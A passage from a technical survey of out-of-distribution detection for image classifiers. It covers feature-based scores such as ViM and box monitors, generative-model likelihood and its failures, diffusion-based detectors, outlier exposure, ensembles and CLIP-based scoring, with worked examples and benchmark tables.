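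### ViM: adding what the logits leave out

A feature distance can also supplement the logits, as in virtual-logit matching (ViM). *In or Out?* (2023) describes ViM's premise that meaningful features lie in a low-dimensional subspace, while OOD features also extend outside it. ViM therefore measures how far an input's features are from a subspace that lies close to the training features.

Wang and colleagues first shift the features so that the logits need no constant term. They then find the D directions that account for most of the size of the training features (the leading eigenvectors of XᵀX, where each row of X is one training image). These directions span the main subspace, and the *residual* r is the part of a new feature vector that lies outside it. ViM converts the length of r into the logit of an imaginary extra class:

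z₀ = α‖r‖, where α = (average largest logit) / (average ‖r‖) on training data

The OOD score is the softmax probability of the extra class. It ranks inputs in the same order as

α‖r‖ − log Σ_k exp(z_k)

which is the energy score plus a term for the residual. Suppose the average largest logit is 10 and the average residual is 0.5, so α = 20. Two inputs both have a log-sum-exp of 12, and the energy score cannot separate them. If their residuals are 0.4 and 0.9, the extra logits are 8 and 18, and the ViM scores are 0.018 and 0.998.

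The table gives AUROC for BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K. The iNaturalist images show plant and animal species.

| Score | Textures | iNaturalist | Average of four OOD datasets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | 0.811 | 0.845 | 0.785 |
| Residual alone | 0.977 | 0.768 | 0.841 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.973 | 0.857 | 0.866 |
| ViM | 0.989 | 0.893 | 0.909 |

ViM beat both of its component scores on all four datasets. On iNaturalist, however, two detectors that do not use the residual did better, including ReAct at 0.915. The iNaturalist images had the smallest residuals of the four datasets (4.65 on average, against 8.16 for textures), so the residual helped ViM less there. Wang and colleagues also found that varying D over a wide range had little effect and that multiplying α by various factors did not improve overall performance. Across Müller and Hein's 44 models, ViM had an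 average FPR95 of 41.9%, about the same as the plain Mahalanobis distance and 7 points worse than the normalised one.

### Boxes and activation patterns

Researchers in formal verification, who try to prove properties of software, developed a different kind of detector. The *box monitor* in *Outside the Box* (2019) records the smallest and largest value that each feature in chosen layers takes on the training data, often separately for each class. In use, it rejects an input if any feature falls outside its range, so its output is a yes or no instead of a graded score. It needs access only to the values in those layers, not to the training process, and requires no assumptions about the data distribution.

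A related monitor records only which features are on (above zero) and which are off. It stores the on/off patterns that occur in training and rejects any input that produces a new one, although a developer can allow patterns that differ in a few features.

Suppose the training features are (0, 3) and (3, 0). The box allows both features to range from 0 to 3, so it accepts (3, 3), a combination that never occurred in training. The pattern monitor rejects (3, 3) because both features are on. It accepts (0, 300), whose pattern did occur in training, but the box rejects that input because 300 is far outside its range. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes errors like accepting (3, 3) as a precision problem of boxes. Using several smaller boxes reduces the problem, and here one box around each training point would exclude (3, 3).

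Boxes can also be too tight. If a class has 1,000 training images, a new ID image has a 2 in 1,001 chance of falling outside the training range for any given feature, assuming the feature varies continuously. With 2,048 features, an ID image would have about four values out of range on average, or closer to two if the features are rectified, since their minimum is usually zero. A strict monitor could therefore reject many ordinary inputs. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (2022) defines a more flexible version with several boxes and a buffer around each range, and notes that a monitor can also check just a subset of the features. Widening the buffer has the same effect as raising a threshold.

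Boxes can also help with verification. An entire network may be too large to verify, but engineers can try to prove that its later layers behave safely whenever the features are inside the box. The monitor then checks during operation that the features are inside it. The proof does not cover the earlier layers, which could still turn an image of a pedestrian into features typical of an empty road.

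### Storage, speed and the choice of layer

The detectors differ greatly in how much they store. These are estimates for a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features, 1,000 classes and about a million training images.

| Detector | Stored data | Numbers to store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mahalanobis | 1,000 means, one matrix | 6 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus one mean and one matrix | 10 million |
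| Nearest neighbours | All training features | 2 billion |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% sample | 10,000 feature vectors | 20 million |
| ViM with D = 1,000 | 1,000 directions | 2 million |
| One box per class | Two limits per feature and class | 4 million |

At four bytes per number, the full nearest-neighbour detector needs about 8 gigabytes and the others less than 100 megabytes. Using the 1% sample seems to lose almost no detection performance. With k reduced in proportion to the sample, Sun and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 54.3%, compared with 54.7% for the full set.

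They also timed the detectors. Classifying an image and computing its softmax score took 7.04 milliseconds. Nearest neighbours took 10.31 milliseconds with all the data and 7.04 with the sample, while Mahalanobis took 35.83. Some of the Mahalanobis time may come from the implementation, because a developer can multiply the features by Σ^(−1/2) once and then compute ordinary distances. Wang and colleagues estimated that ViM adds about as much computation as one more final layer. Checking a box takes only two comparisons per feature, and *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) chose boxes over more complicated shapes partly because they need little computation.

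The choice of layer can affect detection more than the scoring formula does. Lee and colleagues computed a Mahalanobis score at several layers and combined the scores with learned weights. They also changed the input slightly before scoring, much as ODIN does. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers as OOD data, the plain detector had an FPR95 of 45.5%. Combining layers alone reduced this to 8.6%, changing the input alone to 7.7%, and doing both to 3.6%. ODIN had an FPR95 of 13.5%.

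Lee and colleagues tuned the Mahalanobis detector's layer weights and input perturbation on 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset used for testing. When they tuned on deliberately manipulated ID images instead, the share of house-number images accepted as ID with a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. On BiT, Wang and colleagues found that including lower layers reduced the detector's average AUROC from 0.866 to 0.56. Most later work uses only the last features before the logits, so there are no layer weights to tune.

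## Modelling the input data itself

A detector that models the images themselves does not use the classifier, so it can in principle catch an unfamiliar input that the classifier maps to familiar features. It needs only unlabelled ID images. However, it has no information about which properties of an image matter, and a few crude ones can dominate its score.

### Likelihood

A *generative model* learns a probability density p(x) over whole images. Training adjusts the model until the training images have as high a density as possible, so a natural OOD score is

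S(x) = −log p(x)

The best-known models compute this density in different ways. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) describes each image by a short code and gives only a lower bound on log p(x). A *flow* such as Glow uses an invertible function f to turn the image into a vector z with a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian:

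log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The second term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x.

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested whether deep generative models give unfamiliar images a low likelihood. They reported results in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a higher number means a lower likelihood.

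| Glow trained on | ID test images | OOD images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |

Both models assigned higher likelihoods to the OOD images than to their training images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of likelihoods was shifted higher for the house-number images, so the gap was not caused by a few outliers.

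Glow also gave house numbers a higher likelihood than its training data when it was trained on CelebA (faces) or ImageNet. The ImageNet model gave CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 a higher likelihood too, though by a smaller margin. PixelCNN and a VAE showed the same reversal on the two pairs in the table. Averaging five Glow models did not remove it, and stopping training early would not have helped. The effect runs in only one direction, as a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than its training data.

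### Why simple images look familiar

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the reversal to the spread of the pixel values. Suppose the model is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ². The average log-likelihood of any dataset under it is

E[log p(x)] = constant − E[x²] / (2σ²)

A dataset with the same mean as the training data and a smaller variance therefore has a higher average likelihood. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images and a smaller variance, so their distribution lies "inside" that of CIFAR-10. The researchers derived a similar expression for a restricted version of Glow in which the stretching term is the same for every image. The expression is a local approximation, but it implies that moving an image's pixels towards mid-grey should raise its likelihood. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, and the likelihood rose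 for both.

Other work links high likelihood to smoothness in the image. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that smooth local patches can dominate the likelihood, and that a fully connected network, which has no built-in preference for local patterns, detected OOD images better than a convolutional Glow. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (2019) found that the CIFAR-10 images with the highest likelihood tended to have dull backgrounds. Its model gave house numbers a slightly lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10, so the order was not reversed, but the two distributions overlapped heavily.

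Another explanation starts from the difference between density and probability. Take a Gaussian with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is highest at the origin, but almost every sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away, because there is far more volume at that distance. The samples form a thin shell, which is roughly the *typical set*. A sample near the origin would be extremely unlikely, despite the higher density there.

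### Likelihood ratios and typicality tests

One repair compares two models. The unified survey describes a version that trains one generative model on a broad collection of images and another on the ID data, and uses the ratio of their likelihoods:

S(x) = log p_general(x) − log p_ID(x)

In an invented example, a CIFAR-10 photograph takes 3.4 bits per dimension under the ID model and 3.6 under the general one, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.3. The ID model alone ranks the house number as more familiar because it takes fewer bits. The likelihood ratio, expressed as the difference in bits, is −0.2 for the photograph and +0.1 for the house number, which correctly ranks the photograph as more familiar. The house number's simplicity lowers both of its figures, so its effect largely cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A complexity correction works in much the same way, but uses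 an ordinary image compressor as the general model and subtracts the image's compressed size from the number of bits the ID model needs.

The typicality test keeps one model and rejects likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. For a batch of M inputs, it computes

S = | −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the average of −log p(x) on ID data. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), a follow-up by Nalisnick and others, applied it to batches, where averaging reduces the random variation between images. A system that must judge each camera frame separately has M = 1 and loses this advantage.

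The test can also miss atypical inputs because it relies on a single number. In the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian, a vector whose entries are all 1 has length √3,072, so its likelihood is typical. But its average entry is 1, while the average entry of a real sample is almost always within 0.06 of zero. Li and colleagues point out more generally that typicality depends on which property one measures, and that the choice can be arbitrary.

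The repairs had modest results in a recent comparison. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) took each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and CelebA as ID data against the other three. Over the twelve pairs, the typicality test had an average AUROC of 0.701, compared with 0.584 for the likelihood of a diffusion model and 0.576 for the complexity correction. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) proposes a score based on gradients of the likelihood. This score beat typicality on most dataset pairs with Glow, but neither method was consistently better with diffusion models. The same paper notes that results can vary greatly with the model, and even with the algorithm that resizes the images.

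### A better model can be a worse detector

Even a perfect model can be worse at detecting OOD inputs than a terrible one, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. ID inputs X come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and OOD inputs Y come from N(2, 1).

Scoring by the true ID density gives S(x) = x²/2 plus a constant, so the detector ranks inputs by |x|. Its AUROC is the probability that |Y| > |X|, which is the same as

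Y² − X² = (Y − X)(Y + X) > 0

Both Y − X and Y + X have mean 2 and variance 2. Their covariance is Var(Y) − Var(X) = 0, and because they are jointly normal this makes them independent. Each is positive with probability Φ(2/√2) = Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of N(0, 1). The product is positive if both are positive or both are negative:

AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² ≈ 0.855

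Now replace the true density with N(μ, 1), where μ is far to the left, say −1,000. Every input lies to the right of the centre, so inputs further to the right always get higher scores. The detector ranks by x itself, and its AUROC is the probability that Y > X:

AUROC = Φ(√2) ≈ 0.921

The wrong model scores higher than the true density because it does not flag inputs on the left. The true density is the same at −2 and +2, so it ranks them as equally suspicious, although +2 is a common OOD value and −2 is a very rare one. The best possible ranking uses the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density, here exp(2x − 2), which increases with x. The wrong model happens to rank inputs in the same order, so no detector can beat its score of 0.921.

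The advantage depends entirely on where the OOD data lie, as repeating the calculation with OOD data from N(−2, 1) shows.

| Centre of the model | OOD data N(2, 1) | OOD data N(−2, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the truth) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| Far to the left | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The example does not justify using bad models. A developer who does not know the direction of the shift has good reason to prefer the true density, which does equally well in both directions. But the example does show that a higher likelihood on ID test data is not evidence of better detection, so a developer can't use it to choose between two input models.

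Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real networks. They started from the Mahalanobis detector's Gaussian model of ImageNet features in a ResNet-50 and moved its covariance step by step towards the identity matrix. This worsened the fit to ID data but steadily improved the detection of images from classes outside ImageNet-1K. As the likelihood improved in flows trained on CelebA, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 rose at first and eventually fell.

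Density can be misleading partly because it reflects details that are irrelevant to the task. If the training data contain as many cats as dogs, but 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog, a model that captures the breeds gives a typical dog one hundredth of the probability of a typical cat, and so scores the dog as far more unfamiliar. Lu and colleagues describe a newer criterion that tries to avoid relying on density alone. It accepts an input only if the input has a high likelihood and the region around it holds a non-negligible share of the probability. The method judges the second condition from the number of directions in which the model's data vary near the input.

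### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* compresses an image x into a short code and reconstructs the image from that code as x̂. It is trained only on ID images, so it should reconstruct others badly, and the score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖². But a simple image is easy to reconstruct even when it is OOD, so simple OOD images can again be mistaken for ID ones.

*Diffusion models*, which lie behind many modern image generators, offer a stronger version. Training adds random noise to images and teaches a network D to recover the originals. A detector adds noise ε to a new input and measures how well the network restores it:

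S(x) = average of ‖D(αx + βε) − x‖² over noise samples and noise levels

where α and β set how much image and how much noise the mixture contains. DDPM-OOD, one of the first such detectors, combines errors from several noise levels. LMD instead damages the image and compares it with the model's repaired version.

These networks can restore images unlike any they were trained on. Li and colleagues found that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet-1K often reconstructed texture photographs accurately. The model's training loss, used as an OOD score, performed very poorly on textures but reasonably well on the plants and animals of iNaturalist.

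A simple example based on a theorem by Javid and colleagues shows how the order can reverse. Suppose every ID input is either −1 or +1, equally often, and an OOD input is 0. Under heavy noise, the two ID values are hard to distinguish, so the network minimises its expected squared error by returning a value close to 0. The squared error is then about 1 for ID inputs and about 0 for the OOD input. With light noise, the network returns the nearer of −1 and +1, so the error is about 0 for ID inputs and about 1 for the OOD input, which is the correct order.

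This contradicts the argument in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) that an ID-trained network has systematically larger error on OOD images. That argument rests on an inequality that compares two networks on the same OOD images, where the network trained on ID data does worse than the one trained on OOD data. But a detector has to compare ID and OOD images under a single network. Javid and colleagues (Shoushtari worked on both papers) add the missing term, which is the difference in how inherently hard the two kinds of image are to denoise. If the OOD images are much easier, this term outweighs the extra error from using a network trained on ID data, and the total error is smaller on OOD images.

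### Diffusion detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors therefore use other signals from the same networks. EigenScore measures how uncertain the network is about the clean image, using the few directions in which plausible clean images vary most. In the toy case, this uncertainty is greatest halfway between −1 and +1, so EigenScore ranks the OOD input correctly even under heavy noise. DUO adds small disturbances to the noisy image, measures how strongly an intermediate layer responds, and combines the result with the reconstruction error. DiffPath skips reconstruction and scores the path an image takes as the model turns it into noise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) describes a similar move away from reconstruction.

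The table gives AUROCs from the comparison by Javid and colleagues, with the time per image on an Nvidia A100 processor.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers | Average of 12 pairs | Seconds per image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DDPM-OOD | 0.618 | 0.944 | 0.817 | 3.62 |
| DiffPath | 0.554 | 0.729 | 0.784 | 0.29 |
| EigenScore | 0.880 | 0.810 | 0.838 | 9.48 |
| DUO | 0.876 | 0.986 | 0.897 | 0.28 |

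Some of DUO's results were much weaker than its average. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, it scored 0.657 against CIFAR-10 and only 0.544 against faces, where DiffPath scored 0.887. DiffPath scored 0.328, well below chance, with house numbers as ID data and faces as OOD data. The researchers were testing their own method. Their comparison also includes no detector that uses a classifier, so it does not show whether a team that already has a classifier should add a diffusion model.

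Speed is another obstacle. DUO takes 0.28 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, which is fewer than four frames a second. It also requires a diffusion model trained on the ID data, and training one may be impractical when those data are scarce.

### Simple image statistics

Generative models respond strongly to contrast and smoothness, but one can also measure such properties directly. For a camera, four statistics that take little compute cover many of the faults a picture can have.

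| Statistic | Calculation | What might push it out of range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness | Average pixel value | Darkness, overexposure |
| Saturation | Average strength of the colours | Fog, a failed colour channel |
| Entropy | −Σ hᵢ log₂ hᵢ, where hᵢ is the share of pixels at grey level i | A blank frame, heavy noise |
| Edge amount | Share of pixels where brightness changes sharply | Blur, a dirty lens |

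The developer records the range of each statistic on the training images and rejects an input if any of its statistics falls outside the recorded range. Entropy is 0 bits for a uniform frame and at most 8 bits for an image with 256 grey levels. Entropy does not depend on where the pixels are, so shuffling them leaves it unchanged, whereas the amount of edges would usually rise sharply.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on monitors for a runway detector, note in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers can also define the operational design domain through input properties such as brightness and contrast. Engineers can then check the reason for a rejection, such as "too dark", whereas a distance in a 2,048-dimensional feature space has no meaning they can check. These properties can reveal a covariate shift but will miss most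 semantic shifts. For example, a foreign traffic sign in good light has ordinary brightness, saturation, entropy and edges.

### When an input model still helps

The clearest use of modelling the input data is detecting sensor faults, provided the detector rejects unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones. In tests by Nalisnick and colleagues, images of a single uniform colour had the highest likelihood under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension. A detector that rejects only low likelihoods would therefore accept the output of a dead camera. A typicality test should reject it, as should a lower limit on entropy. Pure random noise is easy to detect by its low likelihood, because 256 equally likely values take at least 8 bits each on average under any model.

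The other reason to model the input data is independence from the classifier. An input model's scores stay the same when a developer replaces the classifier, and they are available before the classifier runs. The independence is only partial, since both components usually learn from the same images and receive the same camera signal. A drawback of this independence is that an input model may reject images with light mist that the classifier handles well.

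## Adding outlier examples, several models or large-scale pretraining

A classifier trained only on labelled ID images has no examples of what it should reject. Developers can collect such examples and train on them. They can also train several classifiers and measure how much their predictions differ, or build the detector on a model pretrained on images and captions from the web.

### Outlier exposure

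*Outlier exposure*, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), adds a second term to the training loss:

Loss = average over ID images of −log p_y(x) + λ · average over outliers of −(1/K) Σ_k log p_k(x′)

The first term is the usual classification loss, where y is the correct label. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the network's output for an outlier x′. It is lowest when all K classes get the same probability. For the foreign sign with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the outlier loss is 2.40, while equal probabilities would give log 3 ≈ 1.10. Training on such signs pushes their class probabilities towards a third each, and a low maximum softmax probability can then flag them.

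Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned image classifiers with λ = 0.5. Average AUROC rose from 0.893 to 0.978 on CIFAR-10, from 0.731 to 0.879 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.665 to 0.906 on Places365. To catch 95% of the OOD images, the CIFAR-10 detector had to reject 34.9% of ID images before the fine-tuning and 9.5% after it. (The paper calls this figure FPR95, with the roles of ID and OOD reversed.)

The training outliers for the CIFAR classifiers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. The training outliers did not have to look like the test outliers, since a house-number classifier trained with these natural photographs as outliers also became better at detecting emojis.

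Variety in the outliers mattered more than their number. A random sample of 50,000 of the tiny images worked almost as well as a larger one, but using CIFAR-10's ten classes as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier hardly helped. ID images with added noise did not work either, because the classifier learned only to recognise the noise. Giving more weight to difficult outliers, which are very close to the ID data, improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of plain noise.

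Training on outlier examples also partly fixes OOD detection with generative models. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 to give outliers a lower likelihood than ID images, which raised its AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758.

### An extra class for outliers

A developer can instead give the classifier one more class, K + 1, and label every outlier with it. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what the two approaches would learn with unlimited data and an ideal network. Both depend on the probability that an input x came from the ID data instead of the outlier set:

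p(ID|x) = p_ID(x) / (p_ID(x) + λ p_out(x))

Here λ is the weight of the outliers relative to the ID data. With an extra class, the ideal network gives class K + 1 a probability of 1 − p(ID|x). With outlier exposure, it mixes the correct class probabilities with the uniform distribution:

p_k(x) = p(ID|x) · p(k|x, ID) + (1 − p(ID|x)) / K

If there are ten classes, p(ID|x) is 0.9 and the most likely class has a probability of 0.95 given that x is ID, the network's top probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1/10 = 0.865. If p(ID|x) is 0.05, the top probability is at most 0.145.

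The formula for p(ID|x) is undefined where the ID data and the training outliers both have zero density. For an input that resembles neither, even the ideal solution does not determine the score, which then depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

The analysis also helps explain why likelihood works so badly as an OOD score. If the outliers are images of uniform random pixels, their density is the same everywhere, so p(ID|x) ranks inputs in the same order as p_ID(x). A perfect likelihood model is therefore equivalent to a detector trained only to tell ID images from random noise, and there is little reason to expect such a detector to flag a photograph of a new class as OOD.

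The extra class gives two natural scores. One is the probability of class K + 1. The other is the negative of the highest probability among the known classes, which also rises when the classifier splits its probability among several known classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared these scores with outlier exposure, using the same network, training schedule and outliers (photographs from the OpenImages collection) for both methods. The table gives FPR95.

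| Training and score | CIFAR-10 as ID: average | CIFAR-10 as ID: CIFAR-100 as OOD | CIFAR-100 as ID: average | CIFAR-100 as ID: CIFAR-10 as OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, maximum softmax | 53.0% | 60.4% | 67.6% | 80.6% |
| Outlier exposure, maximum softmax | 15.2% | 54.1% | 35.0% | 84.6% |
| Extra class, its own probability | 18.8% | 72.0% | 31.1% | 93.9% |
| Extra class, highest known class | 16.5% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 84.5% |

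The averages look excellent partly because they include two datasets of artificial noise and one of classroom scenes, on which outlier exposure brought the FPR95 to zero or nearly zero. On near-OOD images, the gain was small with CIFAR-10 as ID data, and with CIFAR-100 every version trained on outliers did worse than ordinary training. The extra class's probability was the worst score for near-OOD images, probably because it depends most heavily on the particular outliers used in training. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend the highest known-class probability as the safest score when future outliers are unknown.

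The extra class makes more sense if the developer knows what the outliers will be. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant-disease classifiers, treats this method as a rough upper bound on what detectors can achieve with labelled examples of the OOD distribution, and calls having such examples a demanding assumption.

### Synthetic outliers

Real outliers can be hard to collect, and someone has to check that none of them show ID classes. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, create artificial ones among the features instead. VOS stands for "virtual outlier synthesis", and it repeats these steps during training:

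1. Fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, with one covariance matrix for all classes, as the Mahalanobis detector does.
2. Draw 10,000 random points from each class's Gaussian and keep the least likely one as a virtual outlier.
3. Compute the logits and the energy score for the virtual outliers and for real ID inputs. Add a loss that pushes the energy score up for the outliers and down for the ID inputs.

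Unlike ordinary training, the loss in step 3 gives the network a reason to make the overall level of the logits informative.

In the earlier example with two features, give-way signs had a mean of (6, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The least likely of 10,000 points would typically be about 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, for instance at (6, 2.2), but it could also be at (−2.8, 0), which is only 1.6 standard deviations from the stop-sign mean of (−6, 0). The selection rule uses only the likelihood under the outlier's own class, so training would treat a normal stop sign's features as an outlier. This should be rarer with hundreds of features, because few directions lead from one class to another.

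On CIFAR-10, VOS reduced the average FPR95 from the energy score's 33.0% to 24.9% with a Wide ResNet, and from 27.4% to 22.5% with a DenseNet. The Wide ResNet's accuracy fell only from 94.84% to 94.68%. In an object detector, VOS had an AUROC of 0.887, close to the 0.902 of outlier exposure with real images.

Later methods search for outliers more carefully. Lu and colleagues describe HamOS, a 2025 method that moves through feature space in a chain of steps, guided by the distance to the nearest ID features. In *Outlier Synthesis via Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), HamOS had an FPR95 of 10.5% and an AUROC of 0.971 on CIFAR-10, and 46.7% and 0.836 on CIFAR-100. Raising one setting from its default of 0.1 to 0.5 increased the CIFAR-10 FPR95 to 17.4%, so the best result depends on some tuning.

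Other methods generate whole images. Hendrycks and colleagues tested outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), an older type of image generator. These raised the AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.881 to 0.896, while real outliers raised it to 0.972. Diffusion models produce much better images. Dream-OOD, the method in *Dream the Impossible* (2023), used Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 outlier images for a classifier with 100 ImageNet classes. Its FPR95 on scenes from Places was 39.9%, about 20 points lower than that of the best competitor, which created outliers in feature space. *GOOD* (2025) generates 12,500 outliers by guiding the diffusion process with the image and 10,500 by guiding it with the image's features.

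People can judge by eye whether generated images are sensible outliers, which they cannot do with points in feature space. But Stable Diffusion was trained on a vast number of captioned web images, so its outliers reflect knowledge from outside the ID data, possibly including knowledge of the classes in the OOD test.

### When training outliers resemble the test outliers

If the training outliers contain the same kinds of things as the OOD test set, OOD detection becomes an ordinary classification task. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from the Tiny Images dataset so that no picture appeared in both sets. But both CIFAR datasets were drawn from Tiny Images, which still contains other pictures of the same kinds of objects after the CIFAR images are removed.

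Zhang and colleagues therefore require training and test outliers to have no classes in common. For the CIFAR benchmarks, they used 597 ImageNet classes that appear in neither the ID data nor the OOD tests as training outliers. Under this rule, they measured the following AUROCs (near-OOD / far-OOD).

| ID data | Maximum softmax | Outlier exposure | Energy | VOS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.880 / 0.907 | 0.948 / 0.960 | 0.876 / 0.912 | 0.877 / 0.908 |
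| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 / 0.778 | 0.883 / 0.814 | 0.809 / 0.798 | 0.809 / 0.813 |
| ImageNet-200 | 0.833 / 0.901 | 0.848 / 0.890 | 0.825 / 0.909 | 0.825 / 0.910 |

VOS performed almost the same as the plain energy score, except that it did better on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. The improvement that Du and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 did not appear with this network and these tests.

Outlier exposure clearly helped on CIFAR, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data help mainly when they resemble the test outliers. One of the near-OOD tests for CIFAR uses Tiny ImageNet, which comes from the same source as the 597 outlier classes used in training. On ImageNet-200, near-OOD detection improved only slightly and far-OOD detection got slightly worse. This explanation fits the far-OOD result on CIFAR-10 less well, because AUROC rose by about 5 points even though digits and textures look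 little like the training outliers.

*Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses a stricter rule. In its benchmark, models train on far-OOD data when they are tested on near-OOD data, and vice versa. The rule is meant to stop a model from memorising one dataset's peculiarities, which excluding shared classes does not prevent. It is also closer to the situation of a developer who does not know which OOD inputs the model will encounter.

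Another reason some older results are now difficult to repeat is that they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset its creators withdrew after other researchers pointed out that it contained offensive images. Outlier exposure can also harm classification. Li and colleagues found that it reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on covariate-shifted images by over 10%.

### Disagreement between several models

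An *ensemble* can be trained without outlier examples. The developer trains the same network several times from different random starting points. The copies usually make the same predictions on inputs like the training data, because they were all trained to match the same labels. Training does not fix their predictions on unfamiliar inputs, so those predictions may differ.

The simplest ensemble score averages the M networks' probabilities for each class and takes the highest average. But averaging hides whether the networks are each uncertain or disagree with one another. Suppose there are two classes and two networks. For a half-hidden sign, both networks give (0.5, 0.5). For a foreign sign, one gives (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99). The average is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases.

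Entropy can separate the two cases. The entropy of a set of probabilities, H(p) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k, is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even choice between two classes. If p̄ is the average of the networks' probabilities, then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + model part

The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, often called *aleatoric* or data uncertainty. It is high when the input is ambiguous, and more training data would not remove it. The remainder is the *epistemic* or model uncertainty, which is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities and grows as they disagree more.

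| Input | Total | Data part | Model part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-hidden sign | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit | 0 bits |
| Foreign sign | 1.00 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits |

The model part of the uncertainty is therefore the natural OOD score. The total uncertainty is more useful for deciding whether to trust a prediction, because predictions about the half-hidden sign also need to be treated with caution.

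Bayesian methods give this calculation a theoretical basis. Instead of choosing one set of weights w, they keep a probability distribution over all the weights that are plausible given the training data, and average the predictions over it:

p(y|x, data) = ∫ p(y|x, w) p(w|data) dw

The integral is impractical to compute for a deep network, so practical methods average over a sample of weights. The networks in an ensemble can serve as a rough sample. *Monte Carlo dropout* gets a sample from a single network by running the same input several times and randomly switching off some of the network's internal values each time. Both methods need multiple passes for each input, which Du and colleagues say takes a lot of computation for large models and datasets. Five networks need about five times as much computation as one, though running them in parallel on extra hardware can save time.

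A more basic weakness is that the networks may agree on unfamiliar inputs. They share the same training images and list of classes, so they may all learn to classify any red octagon as a stop sign. If a foreign sign is a red octagon, every network can return (0.99, 0.01), and the model part is then zero. Adding more networks would not help unless some of them learned different features.

### Comparing images with words

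CLIP is a vision-language model trained on images and captions from the web. Its image encoder and text encoder each produce a vector, and training made the vectors of matching images and captions point in similar directions. To classify an image, a developer writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a stop sign", and computes the cosine similarity s_k between the image's vector and the vector of the phrase for class k. The predicted class is the one with the highest similarity. This is called *zero-shot* classification because it needs no labelled images of the classes.

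Maximum concept matching (MCM) turns the similarities into an OOD score by treating them as logits:

S(x) = −max_k exp(s_k/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

As Zhang and colleagues point out, this score is equivalent to the maximum softmax probability, so it also ignores the overall level of the similarities. Some researchers leave out the softmax. For example, *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines MCM as the largest similarity, which behaves more like the maximum logit.

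NegLabel adds *negative labels*, words for things that are not among the ID classes. It takes them from a large lexical database and keeps thousands of words whose text vectors are far from those of the class names. The OOD score is the share of the softmax that goes to the ID classes, with its sign changed:

S(x) = −Σ_ID exp(s_k/τ) / (Σ_ID exp(s_k/τ) + Σ_neg exp(s_j/τ))

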